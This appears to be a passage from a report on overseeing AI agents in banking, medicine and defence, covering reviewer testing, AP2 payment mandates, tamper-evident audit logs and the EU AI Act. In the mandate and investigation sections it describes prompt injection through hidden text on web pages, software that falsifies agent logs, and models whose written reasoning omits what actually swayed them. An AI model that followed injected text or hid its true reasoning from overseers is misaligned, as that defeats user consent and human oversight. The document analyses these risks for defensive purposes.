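The extra 200 random cases are the only check on the 9,000 decisions that the risk rules did not select for review. They reveal only about one more error every three days, but after a month reviewers would have found about nine, enough to notice a pattern and improve the rules. Reviewers could also spend three minutes on each case in the riskiest tenth. This would take 50 hours a day, less than a third of the time needed for a hurried look at everything.

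Risk also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If 200 of the daily decisions are payments of $50,000, with the same error rate as the rest, a reviewer who reads all 200 will see only one error a day. Catching it could save more money than catching the other 49 if those cost $20 each. Managers who judge reviewers by the number of errors they find would move them away from these payments to decisions where mistakes do less harm.

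### When review makes a good system worse

Adding people can make a good system's decisions worse. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on car loans in which an algorithm earned 10.2% higher loan profits than human underwriters, with 6.8% lower default rates. In medicine, *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 physicians, who scored 76% with a language model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a newer trial in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses, but physicians using it were again not clearly better than the AI alone.

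Review can also do more harm than good when errors are rare. Suppose reviewers check all 10,000 decisions a day, of which 0.5% are wrong. If they catch 70% of the errors but wrongly refuse 1% of the correct decisions, they block about 100 good decisions a day to catch 35 bad ones. Let *e* be the agent's error rate, *c* the share of errors that reviewers catch and *f* the share of correct decisions they wrongly refuse. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, review does more good than harm only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. In this example, reviewers would have to refuse fewer than about one in 284 correct decisions for review to be worthwhile.

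In the riskiest tenth of decisions, where 3% are wrong, reviewers can refuse about one in 46 before their refusals do more harm than good. They can refuse many more if a refusal only delays a payment by an hour, or if the error they prevent is a fatal overdose. This is a good reason to require approval for a few consequential decisions and let the agent make the rest, with people checking a sample afterwards.

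Human reviewers are not necessarily at their best on risky cases. In the car loan experiment, human underwriters matched the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but did worse on harder ones. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that if a lender has people review cases where the model is unsure, a prejudiced reviewer may refuse applicants the model would have accepted. Reviewers therefore need some advantage over the agent in the cases they receive, such as being able to phone the customer or check a record the agent can't access.

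The evidence on human review is mixed. In an experiment with a large European savings bank, *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) found that giving a banker the final say over AI investment advice did not lower its quality. Reviewers also vary widely. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges who receive algorithmic recommendations, finds that judges often override the recommendations and that only some judges do better than the algorithm. An organisation therefore needs to measure whether its own reviewers do better than the AI.

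### Testing the reviewers

The most direct way to test whether reviewers catch errors is to plant some. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. A bank could insert forged invoices among its agent's payments, and a clinic could insert prescription renewals with a dangerous drug interaction, as long as the system stops any that the reviewer approves. Planted renewals would have shown how many bad renewals Utah's physicians themselves missed, which the state's results don't show.

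A reviewer who spends a minute on each decision sees 480 in an eight-hour shift, with two or three real errors among them. Planting two more errors a day would give 100 test cases in about ten working weeks. If the reviewer caught 70 of them, the true catch rate would probably be between about 60% and 80%. Planting many more each day would give a result sooner, but reviewers who meet errors constantly stay more alert than usual, so the test would overstate their normal catch rate. The planted errors should also resemble the agent's real mistakes, including the subtle ones.

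Refusal rates are easier to collect. At an error rate of 0.5%, a reviewer who catches 70% of errors would refuse an average of three or four decisions in every 1,000, even if they never refused a correct one. The chance that such a reviewer refuses none of 1,000 decisions is only about 3%, so a long run of approvals is worth investigating. Refusals should not have a quota, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting correct decisions.

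The time a reviewer spends on each case can show which approvals were too quick to involve any checking. It is more informative alongside a record of which documents the reviewer opened, since a case can stay open on screen while nobody is reading it. Reviewers who spend as long on a $20 refund as on a large payment to a new payee may be working at a fixed pace instead of adjusting to the risk of each case, whatever their average time.

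In a blind second review, another person judges the case without seeing the agent's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. These reviews should include some cases the first reviewer approved. Utah's second physician never saw such cases.

Two independent reviews of the same cases also give an estimate of how many errors both reviewers missed. If one reviewer finds 30 errors, the other finds 28, and 21 are the same, the second reviewer has found 21 of the first one's 30, or 70%. If the second reviewer's 28 errors are also about 70% of all the errors, there were about 40 in total. Together the reviewers found 37, so about three remain. The estimate will be too low if both tend to miss the same difficult errors, which is likely if they had the same training.

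Rotating reviewers can keep them from approving one agent's work out of habit. It can also protect their skills if it includes cases they decide without AI, although the Polish study did not test this remedy. Reviewers should learn soon afterwards which planted errors they missed, because in ordinary work they may never hear how an approved case turned out. If most of a team misses the same errors, the most likely causes are too little time, missing information or pressure to approve, which replacing the reviewers would not fix.

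## Identifying an agent and proving who authorised it

A reviewer inside a bank or clinic knows which agent produced a decision, but an outsider who receives an agent's request may not even know that an agent sent it. A bank that gets a payment order, a pharmacy that gets a refill request and a military depot that gets a fuel order all need to find out who or what is asking, whose agent it is, what it may do, and whether that permission is still valid.

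Most payment systems assume that a person is clicking "buy". The overview of Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, lists three things these systems cannot establish when an agent pays: whether the user authorised the purchase, whether the request matches what the user wanted, and who is accountable for a mistake. The law firm Freshfields (2026) notes that an agent can also produce suspicious-looking activity in seconds while acting legitimately, and suggests that fraud checks consider the user's original instruction and the agent's identity.

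The crudest solution is for users to give the agent their bank password. The bank then cannot tell the agent from the user, the agent can do everything the user can, and the user has to change the password to stop it. A better scheme gives the agent its own identifier, linked to a person or company that answers for it, and a separate permission with limits. The bank checks both before acting on the agent's request. The permission ends at a set time, or earlier if the user withdraws it.

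### How a digital signature works

A digital signature depends on a pair of very large numbers called keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and can share the public key with anyone. To sign a document, software combines the private key with the exact text to produce another number, the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the text, but nobody can realistically forge one without the private key. If someone changes $200 to $2,000 after the owner signs, the check fails.

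A valid signature shows only that somebody used the private key, so the recipient also needs a reason to believe that the key belongs to the user. AP2 allows two arrangements. In one, a bank or other issuer vouches for the key of a user it knows, and the user can then authorise many different agents with that key. In the other, the company that provides the agent obtains the user's consent and signs on the user's behalf. The second arrangement is simpler to set up, but every shop and bank has to decide which agent companies to trust. It also provides weaker evidence in a dispute about an agent's mistake, because the proof of the user's consent comes from the company whose agent made the mistake.

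### One payment, from instruction to check

Suppose a user tells a shopping agent to buy a pair of limited-edition gold trainers, women's size 9, for no more than $200, and then goes out. This example combines details from several samples in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*.

The agent drafts two linked permissions, which the protocol calls mandates. The checkout mandate tells the shop which shoes the agent may buy. The payment mandate tells the user's bank what the agent may spend. A part of the app that no language model controls shows both to the user, who approves them with a fingerprint, and the app signs them. According to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the signed permission for the bank can contain these fields:

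| Field | Value in the example | What the bank checks |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | One named shop | Is the money going to that shop? |
| Maximum sum | $200 | Is the price within the limit, and in dollars? |
| Purpose | A code derived from the checkout mandate | Does the payment belong to that purchase? |
| Expiry | One hour after signing | Is there still time? |
| Agent's public key | A key that belongs to this agent | Did the same agent sign the final request? |

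The agent finds the shoes for $199, and the shop signs a statement of the item and price. The agent then signs a final payment request with its own key. The bank checks the user's signature, the agent's signature and every condition in the mandate. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary, predictable code to make these checks, even if the bank uses language models elsewhere. The code must refuse the payment if the mandate contains a condition it doesn't recognise.

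If everything matches, the bank releases a payment token for this purchase. The shop compares the checkout mandate with what it is about to sell, then takes the payment. The shop and its payment processor then return signed receipts, which can go into the agent's audit trail.

The same structure would suit other kinds of permission. A prescription could name the patient, drug, dose and expiry date, and a fuel order could name the unit and the maximum quantity. But the identifier has to identify the right party. The clinician named on a Doctronic renewal may have had no part in it, so a signature in that clinician's name would prove little about who made the decision. Naming both the agent and the person accountable for it would be better.

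### Above and below the cap

If the agent tries to spend $240, the purchase fails the bank's check. The bank returns an error receipt and releases no token, so the shop gets no money. The shop or bank can also ask the user to approve the purchase directly. The cap holds whatever the language model does, just as a refund limit in a bank's own payment system would.

The cap is less secure against repeated spending. A manipulated agent might try to use one $200 mandate for two purchases of $150. AP2's *Flow Examples* forbid an agent to sign overlapping requests, but under the protocol banks and card networks "may" reject them and don't have to, so a bank that doesn't track the total spent under each mandate could pay both.

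Even the size of the cap can be ambiguous. The documentation defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, and $200 appears as 20000 in the sample mandate, but a shorter example on the same page has a maximum of 100.50. A program that treated 20000 as dollars would apply a limit of $20,000 instead of $200. The protocol is at version 0.2, and a standards process should remove mistakes like this before many banks depend on the protocol.

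If the agent stayed within the cap but put size 8 in the basket, the shop's software would reject the purchase, because the sample checkout mandate names a product code that includes the size. If the user had authorised only "running shoes under $200", the wrong pair would pass every check. The bank could not notice the mistake, because it sees a code for the purchase, not which shoes were bought.

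Many requests are hard to put into exact terms. Google's documentation gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for less than $1,000. Software can check the number and price, but it cannot check "close to the main stage" unless the seller labels its seats that way. A seller that is unsure can ask the user to confirm.

The agent also writes the mandate. If it misunderstands the request, the only remaining check is the user reading the approval screen. A user who approves a mandate for size 6 has authorised size 6, even if they asked for a different size. Users who approve several mandates a day may read them no more carefully than a tired reviewer reads an agent's payments.

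This matters legally because, according to a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, one has to work out whether the agent exceeded the payer's authority before deciding who is liable. Signed mandates can settle that almost immediately when a payment exceeds the cap, but they help much less when the agent buys the wrong shoes, because the parties may disagree about what the user meant. There is also generally no legally recognised framework for delegating payment authority to an AI agent, according to Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026).

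### Ending a permission

AP2 relies mainly on short expiry times, and recommends that permission last only as long as the agent needs to finish its task. This works well for a one-off purchase such as shoes, but badly for rent, which the user may want the agent to pay every month for a year. If the user moves out after three months, the agent may still have permission to pay for the other nine.

Withdrawing a permission early is harder because the recipient has to learn about it. The documentation recommends that agent software let users manage their active mandates, but does not specify how a separate signing app, such as a bank's, would do the same. Users should be able to cancel through the bank, since a hijacked agent can't be relied on to cancel its own authority. The bank would then check a current list of cancelled mandates before each payment.

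A drone or a remote military unit may have no connection for checking such a list, so its commander may be unable to withdraw an order. Any order to it therefore needs a short expiry time.

### How far the schemes have got

The payment protocols are the furthest advanced. In April 2026 Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, so that it would not depend on one company's platform (Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). Mastercard also contributed Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google and introduced in March. Kaushik, the Alliance's chief technology officer, calls the two complementary. AP2 standardises how users define and communicate their consent, while Verifiable Intent turns that consent into evidence that a shop or card issuer can check without relying on another company's private logs.

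Neither is a finished standard. According to the FIDO Alliance, a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa will review and develop both. Lumar's *AP2*, a guide for website owners, listed the protocol's adoption as "early pilots" in July, with a flat trend. Visa had connected its own agent payments to ChatGPT by June, according to the Universal Commerce Protocol Blog's *Agent Payments Protocol*, but that is little evidence of how many people use them.

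Researchers have proposed more general schemes. In 2025 Tobin South and colleagues suggested extending OAuth, the standard that lets one app use another without the user's password. An agent would carry one token identifying the user, another identifying the agent and a third recording what the user had delegated. Alan Chan and colleagues had earlier proposed giving each running instance of an AI system an ID that other people could use to look up information such as its safety certifications. In *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Blycha, Myint and colleagues propose an independent register that ties every agent to a legally responsible person. They argue that current protocols can show that an agent was technically authorised, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person had the right to authorise it. An employee could, for instance, validly sign a mandate for a purchase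 the company never allowed them to make. The register is still a proposal, and the paper lists empirical validation among its open questions.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026 (National Law Review, *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). Earlier that month, Booth, Fisher and colleagues published a draft concept paper for NIST, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). It proposes a laboratory demonstration of agent identity inside organisations, using products already on sale, which would lead to a practical guide (Hogan Lovells, *Shaping the future of AI security*). The paper drew more than 600 formal responses. In November, Galluzzo, who co-wrote the paper, was still presenting that feedback and the next steps (*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*,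 2026), so banks and hospitals do not yet have a guide to follow.

Britain's plan is broader but even less developed. In an October 2026 speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026), the FCA's Jessica Rusu set out a plan for an agentic finance framework. The framework would cover agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution (PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance*, 2026). The idea follows the Mills Review, an FCA study of how AI could change retail finance by 2030. Research for the regulator suggests that about one in five UK adults, or 11 million, would probably use AI that can act on its own towards preset goals (International Adviser's *FCA publishes roadmap on how to prepare for next phase*). In the meantime, the expectations the FCA published in November apply existing duties to agents.

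Cost may decide which of these schemes people use. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in payments* (2026) argues that the economics of identity and verification deserve as much attention as the law and technology. GLEIF has an interest here, since it oversees the global system of identification codes for companies, but the point is reasonable, because a small shop will not check mandates if the checks cost more than it loses to fraud.

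### Does identity create trust?

*Know your agent*, a paper on autonomous financial services, describes identity as a fundamental property that agents need in order to serve their users. This is true in that a bank has good reason to refuse an agent it can't identify. A bank also needs to recognise an agent each time to build up a record of its mistakes and learn from them.

But a verified agent may still serve the user badly. The signatures show that someone with the user's key approved certain limits and that a particular agent acted within them. They do not show that the agent understood the request or that nobody manipulated it. Suppose a user authorises headphones for up to $150 from any of three shops, and hidden text on one product page leads the agent to choose a poor model at $149. The purchase would still pass every check, because the signatures are genuine.

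AP2's documentation assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible, treats every agent as a potential attacker, and relies on the mandate to limit the damage. But that limit applies to each user separately, and an attacker can target many users at once. If the same hidden text worked on 5,000 agents with $150 mandates, the total loss could reach $750,000 without any payment exceeding its cap.

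Strong evidence of consent could hurt a user who has been tricked. The protocol describes its records as "non-repudiable", meaning the signer cannot credibly deny having signed. A bank might treat the signed mandate as proof that the user wanted those particular headphones, when it proves only that the user wanted some headphones.

An agent's identifier should specify the version of the model, as a medical licence for an agent should. Otherwise a bank could trust a newer version because of an older version's good record.

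### Sub-agents

An agent may pass part of its job to other agents. An AI agent booking a trip on a $1,000 budget might use separate agents for flights, hotels and a hire car. If it gives each one its full authority, they could spend $3,000 in total while each stays within its limit. Each new permission therefore has to be narrower than the one above it, for example $600, $300 and $100, and carry a signature that lets the hotel trace it back to the traveller. If the traveller cancels the trip, all three permissions should end too.

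The current version of AP2 does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another. Until a standard covers it, the safest arrangement is for sub-agents to search and recommend while the original agent makes every payment, so that one mandate and one running total apply to the whole trip.

### Privacy

A detailed mandate reveals a lot about its owner. AP2 reduces this exposure by splitting the information between the shop, which sees the goods, and the bank, which sees the payment. A code links the two in a dispute. If a user approves five possible shops, the agent shows the bank only the one it used.

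A shop could still learn how much a customer is willing to pay, because the company that processes the shop's payments also checks the payment mandate, and the protocol lets a shop be its own processor. If the shop knew the customer would pay $200, it would have little reason to charge $150. Separately, if a pharmacy, a bank and an online shop all saw the same permanent agent identifier, they could combine their records of the agent's owner. Using a new key for each task would make this harder, but the issuer would have to keep a private record of who owned each key so that investigators could still find the responsible person.

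### Agents with no traceable owner

A fraudster has no reason to register an agent honestly, so a voluntary scheme mostly identifies agents whose owners are willing to answer for them. A recipient can refuse every agent without a verified owner. Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025) suggests that finance is a good place to apply such pressure, because payments pass through relatively few institutions, which can see and block transactions. Banks already have to verify their customers under money-laundering rules and could apply similar checks to agents.

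An untraceable agent without access to payments would find it harder to rent servers or buy services. It might still use cryptocurrency or pay a person to open an account for it. The check would also miss an agent that logs in with a real customer's password, since the bank would take the agent for the customer.

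## Recording and explaining what an agent did

A signed mandate shows what a user allowed an agent to do. When money or medicine goes to the wrong person, an investigator also needs to know what the agent did, in what order and why. The main evidence is the audit trail, a time-ordered record that lets someone who was not there reconstruct the agent's inputs, decisions and actions.

### What an audit trail must hold

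Suppose an agent renews a blood pressure drug that a hospital has told the patient to stop taking. The cause might be a wrong answer from the patient, an out-of-date record, a change to the model or a doctor's hasty approval. To tell these apart, an investigator needs at least seven kinds of information:

| Part of the record | Entry in the example | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Patient asks for a 90-day renewal | Whether the agent did what the patient asked |
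| Model and prompt version | Model version 4.1, standing instructions version 17 | Whether an update introduced the fault |
| Data retrieved | Dispensing history, fetched at 10:02 | Whether the agent could have known of the hospital's advice |
| Tool calls | Interaction check, then a renewal order with drug and dose | What the agent tried to do |
| Permissions | May renew listed drugs for up to 90 days | Whether the agent stayed within its authority |
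| Approvals | A named doctor, at 10:09, after seeing a summary | Who agreed, and on what information |
| Outcome | Pharmacy accepts the order | What actually happened |

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a similar list of eight fields for every action. The record separates the action the model proposed, the command the software ran, and the effect. If the model proposed a dose of 10 mg and a faulty tool ordered 100 mg, the record would show that the fault was in the tool.

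An audit log needs to record the details of each action as well as the action itself. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that a draft internet standard for agent identity lists seven minimum audit fields, which include the action requested but not details such as an email's recipient. An entry recording only that an agent "sent an email" is little help to someone investigating a leak. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that technical logs also tend to omit how people and the agent divided the work, and whether anyone actually oversaw the agent. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the links between each piece of data and the later decisions it fed into are the most expensive information to record.

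### Hash chains

An ordinary log is a file, and anyone with the right access can edit it. A hash chain makes such edits visible. A hash function turns text of any length into a number of fixed length. Changing one letter of the text gives a completely different number, and with a good function such as SHA-256, nobody can realistically find a second text with the same hash. In a chained log, each entry stores a hash computed from its own text and the hash before it:

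h_i = H(h_{i−1}, entry_i)

A toy version shows how this works. Start from 0. For each entry, multiply the previous hash by 7, add the number in the entry, and keep the last three digits. A refund agent has paid ten times what a customer asked for, and an employee later changes the record to hide it:

| Entry | Original hash | Hash after changing $200 to $20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Customer asks for a refund of $20 | 20 | 20 |
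| 2. Agent pays $200 | 340 | 160 |
| 3. Agent closes case 35 | 415 | 155 |

If the employee edits only the text of entry 2, an auditor who recomputes its hash gets 160 but finds 340 in the log. If the employee replaces that hash too, entry 3 no longer matches it. If the employee recalculates every hash from entry 2 onwards, the chain is consistent, and only someone who kept the original final hash, 415, can tell that the log was altered.

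Someone outside the bank's control therefore needs a copy of the latest hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents' permissions, makes the hash available so that operators can store it where nobody can overwrite it. A bank could send it to its auditor every hour, which would leave at most the last hour of entries open to rewriting. The auditor could also use its copy to detect that earlier entries had been deleted from the end of the log, which checking the chain alone would miss because a shortened chain is still valid. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their hashes on a public blockchain for $2.30 per 100,000 events, but they accept that parties who already trust the same auditor may not need a blockchain.

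### Events that never reach the log

A hash chain protects the entries in a log, but it can't show that they were true when written or that every event was recorded. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* using aider, a coding agent. They added a hash chain to its log and made the software write false records as it ran. In 14 runs the software left out one of the model's replies, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

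Records can also have unintentional gaps. SWE-agent, another widely used coding agent, rejects any model reply that contains several tool calls, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of tests, 19 of its 28 records lacked tool calls for this or a similar reason, although each record looked complete. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. They used a language model to assess the source code, and a second model gave the same result for 15 of the 16.

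Comparing an agent's record with a separate log of the messages between its software and the model caught alterations much more reliably than careful reading did. To test reading, researchers altered 115 records in one place each and mixed them with the originals. One AI reader flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. Human annotators, by majority vote of three, flagged 37% and 10%. On 150 new records, with rules fixed in advance, the comparison with the log caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 clean records.

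The second log has to come from a system that the agent and its operators do not control. In Zhao's example, a firm states that a person approves every email with an attachment that its agent sends outside the firm. The agent's log for March is signed and intact and lists three such emails, but the firm's mail gateway recorded four. The agent might have bypassed its log, the log might have lost an entry, or a person might have used the same account. Nobody can tell which happened without another record, such as one showing which program sent the unlisted email.

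Such a statement is easier to disprove than to confirm. One email with no matching entry in a complete record of approvals disproves the firm's statement, but confirming it requires evidence that no email is missing from the records. If the approval server's log for one hour is missing, the correct verdict on an email sent in that hour is "undecidable". Zhao's example is invented and his method has not yet been tested in practice, but auditors have long done something similar by checking companies' accounts against records held by customers and banks.

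Banks and clinics often already have a second record of what an agent did. A bank can compare a refund agent's log with the bank's payment records, and Utah could compare Doctronic's log with pharmacies' dispensing records. A drone operating without a data link is harder to check because its own recorder may hold the only account of what it identified and when it fired.

### Replaying a decision

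An investigator who runs an agent again often can't reproduce its mistake, because a language model assigns probabilities to possible next words and usually picks among them at random. If each step has a 98% chance of coming out the same way, the chance of repeating a whole 20-step run is 0.98^20, or about 67%. For 100 steps, it is about 13%. Turning off the random choice helps, but small differences in how servers group and round their calculations can still change a word, and one changed word can lead to a different action.

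The vendor may also have replaced the model since the incident. Outside data may have changed too, such as a price on a web page, a bank balance or a medical record. Because investigators may be unable to regenerate the data the agent received or the text the model produced, the audit trail has to store both. Investigators can then give the stored data to the same version of the model in a test system that can't send another payment.

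Repeated runs can help investigators find a cause even when they don't reproduce the original run. Suppose a shopping agent paid a fraudster after reading a page with hidden instructions. Investigators could run the case 100 times with the hidden text and 100 times without it. If the agent pays the fraudster in 60 of the first 100 runs and in none of the others, the text very probably caused the payment. This test requires the version of the agent that made the payment, so the deployer's contract with the vendor should require old versions to stay available for as long as customers can bring claims.

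### Three kinds of explanation

People affected by a decision rarely want the whole audit trail. A US lender that refuses someone credit must give them the specific principal reasons, or tell them how to get those reasons. Citing a low score is not specific enough, so the lender might cite missed payments instead. The lender usually finds the factors that lowered the applicant's score most and translates them into standard phrases. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, but the lender need not explain how each one affected the result. If an agent refuses the loan and a language model then writes a plausible reason, that reason could be false.

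Lenders can use feature attribution for a conventional credit model, which divides a score among the inputs. In a simple additive model, an input's contribution is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and a reference value. If a model deducts 2 points for each percentage point of income that goes to debt, an applicant at 45% loses 30 points compared with an average applicant at 30%. Compared with an average *approved* applicant at 20%, the same applicant loses 50 points. The choice of reference can therefore change which reason ranks first.

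Attribution is less clear when inputs interact. Suppose a model deducts 60 points only if an applicant has both a missed payment and high debt. The Shapley method, a common technique from game theory, adds the inputs in every possible order and averages the effect of each. Whichever input comes second accounts for the full 60 points, so each averages 30. This split is fair, but it could mislead an applicant, because fixing either problem alone would restore all 60 points. Attribution also describes only the model, so it cannot show that high debt makes this applicant likely to default.

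Methods that explain a decision by dividing a score among a short list of inputs do not suit an agent that reads several documents and acts over dozens of steps. The most readable account of such an agent's behaviour is its chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before its answer. The model generates this reasoning in the same way as any other text, and may leave out what changed the answer, even though the reasoning looks like a record of the decision.

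### Tests of written reasoning

Researchers usually test whether written reasoning is faithful by planting a hint. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, starts with questions that a model answers correctly, adds a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and keeps the cases where the model switches to that answer. Another model then judges whether the first model acknowledged the hint's influence in its reasoning. If it did so in 120 of 200 switched answers, the score is 60%. The questions are open-ended, so the model is unlikely to arrive at the hinted answer by luck.

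In an early test of this kind in 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used in only 25% of cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found much higher rates in the reasoning of newer open-weight models, which anyone can download. In 10,506 cases where a hint influenced the answer, the reasoning referred to the hint about 88% of the time, but the answer shown to the user did so only about 33% of the time. The hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer in 55.4% of cases, and in neither in 11.8%.

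The improvement since 2025 may be smaller than these figures suggest. The 2026 study looked for keywords, and reasoning can mention a hint without stating that the hint decided the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) shows that results depend heavily on the scoring method, as one method rated 82.6% of the reasoning as faithful and a stricter AI judge rated 69.7% as faithful. A planted hint is also simpler than the many records and instructions that an agent handles during a real task.

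Experts disagree on whether to keep this reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log it, including plans the agent rejected. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because its form varies between models, it can contain private information, and some vendors' contracts forbid customers to store it. The 2026 results are a reason to keep it for consequential acts, since a trail holding only final answers would have missed the hint in more than half of the cases. Investigators should treat the reasoning as a lead and check it by rerunning the case without the suspected influence. Many vendors return only a summary, so a bank may have to negotiate for access to the full text after an incident.

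### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes logging compulsory for uses it classifies as high-risk, but most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, so a lender has to work out for itself what its logs should contain. The standards meant to help with this are still in preparation. According to Zhao, in September an international logging standard had reached its final draft and a European one was awaiting approval.

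Developers, which the Act calls "providers", must also supply complete and correct instructions for use, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 13 Transparency and Provision of Information to Deployers*. Under *Article 26*, deployers must follow those instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. They must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months and tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. Article 19, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, requires providers to keep their own logs for at least six months too. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial law already requires.

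These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July, the EU postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready, as the amending regulation on EUR-Lex explains. The dates now in force depend on the use:

| System | Start of the logging duties |
|---|---|
| AI that assesses a person's creditworthiness | 2 December 2027 |
| Prescription agent that needs outside assessment as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
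| Agent that only pays a household's bills | Probably none, because the Act does not list this use as high-risk |
| Agent used only by an armed force | None |

For medical devices, the Commission may also limit some of the Act's requirements where device law already gives equal protection.

A system put on the market before the new duties take effect is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. A lender could launch a credit system in November 2027 and avoid the duties for as long as it made no significant design changes. How long an agent stays exempt will depend largely on whether replacing its language model counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

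Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to an explanation. Someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on a listed high-risk system can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, so on paper it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it is unclear whether people can use it, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk are postponed and the exemption for older systems seems to cover the whole Act. A refused applicant might have to go to court to establish whether the right applies.

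BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must let people challenge a decision effectively. This is a sensible test, because "insufficient income" may accurately describe why a model refused an applicant but not help the applicant if the lender had the wrong income on file. An explanation that included the income figure would let the applicant spot the mistake.

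None of this covers AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs them, as the European Commission confirms. An armed force's duty to keep records therefore has to come from its own rules or from national law. If a bank and an army used the same model, the Act would still apply to the bank's use. The boundary is less clear for the police because national security is hard to separate from ordinary public security, as Verfassungsblog, a site for legal scholars, points out.

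### Privacy, secrecy and unread logs

When an agent renews a prescription, the audit trail records the patient's illnesses, medicines and conversation with the agent, so it is valuable to thieves as well as investigators. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key and leave only hashes and basic details, such as the time and the tool's name, unencrypted. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand gets three keys and can decrypt only those events. But a court order for the key to a whole batch would expose every event in it.

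Encryption also lets an operator erase private data without breaking the hash chain. In *aiAuthZ*, the operator deletes the encrypted details after a set period but keeps the hashes, so an auditor can still verify that the agent made a decision and what it decided. But if a hash covered only a drug name, anyone could identify the drug by hashing the roughly 190 names on Doctronic's list and looking for a match. Adding a long random number to the text before hashing, and deleting that number along with the details, would prevent this.

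After the details are deleted, however, nobody can find out why the agent made the decision. Six months may be too short for a patient whose kidneys fail slowly, or for a lawsuit that begins two years after the harm. A clinic could instead restrict access to the full record and keep it for as long as patients can sue. This is safer for patients than early deletion if the access controls work, but a large data breach would leave them worse off.

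Military and intelligence logs can reveal sources, tactics and the weaknesses of a weapon, so an armed force can't share them freely with outsiders. It could give an inspector general the final hash of each day's log, which discloses nothing about the contents. If inspectors with security clearance investigated a strike a year later, they could use that day's hash to check that the log hadn't been changed since. They would still need radar tracks, radio messages or other independent records to find out whether anything was missing from it.

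An agent's log is much easier to store than to read. If an agent makes 10,000 decisions a day and each produces 30 events, the log grows by 300,000 events a day. At the 512 bytes per event that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured for their system, that adds about 150 megabytes a day, and publishing the hashes would cost about $7. But a person who spent one minute on each event would need 5,000 hours to read one day's log.

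Most entries will therefore go unread unless something draws attention to them. A consistent format makes them easier to search. In tests on artificial logs, Bindschaedler and colleagues found that searches using labelled fields returned only relevant events. When they searched plain text for the same information, only about one result in 77 was relevant for one question and one in 13 for another. Software can also compare the agent's log with the payment system every night and send the differences to a named employee. That employee could check ten unmatched payments in a morning, and would be more likely to find a missing entry that way than by reading the agent's own log for hours.

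## Disclosure, independent checks and incident reports

Customers, patients and companies that might buy an agent usually can't read its audit trail, so they have to judge the agent by what its developer publishes and what outside checkers find.

### From a developer's word to an outside audit

Suppose a bank is choosing an AI agent to handle refunds. The vendor's own statement that the agent is safe is the weakest evidence, because the bank cannot check it. A system card is more useful because it gives the bank specific results to question. Developers publish these documents with new models to describe what a model can do, how they tested it and what problems they found. But the developer chose the tests, and the card usually covers only the model, not the refund agent that another firm built around it.

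With standardised disclosure, every vendor answers the same questions, so the bank can compare answers and see what a vendor left unanswered. In certification, an outsider checks the vendor against a written standard, and the certificate's value depends on what that standard covers. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, shows that a company has orderly procedures, but not that its agent refunds the right people. The FDA's authorisation of eye-screening software was stronger evidence because it was based on a trial of the product itself.

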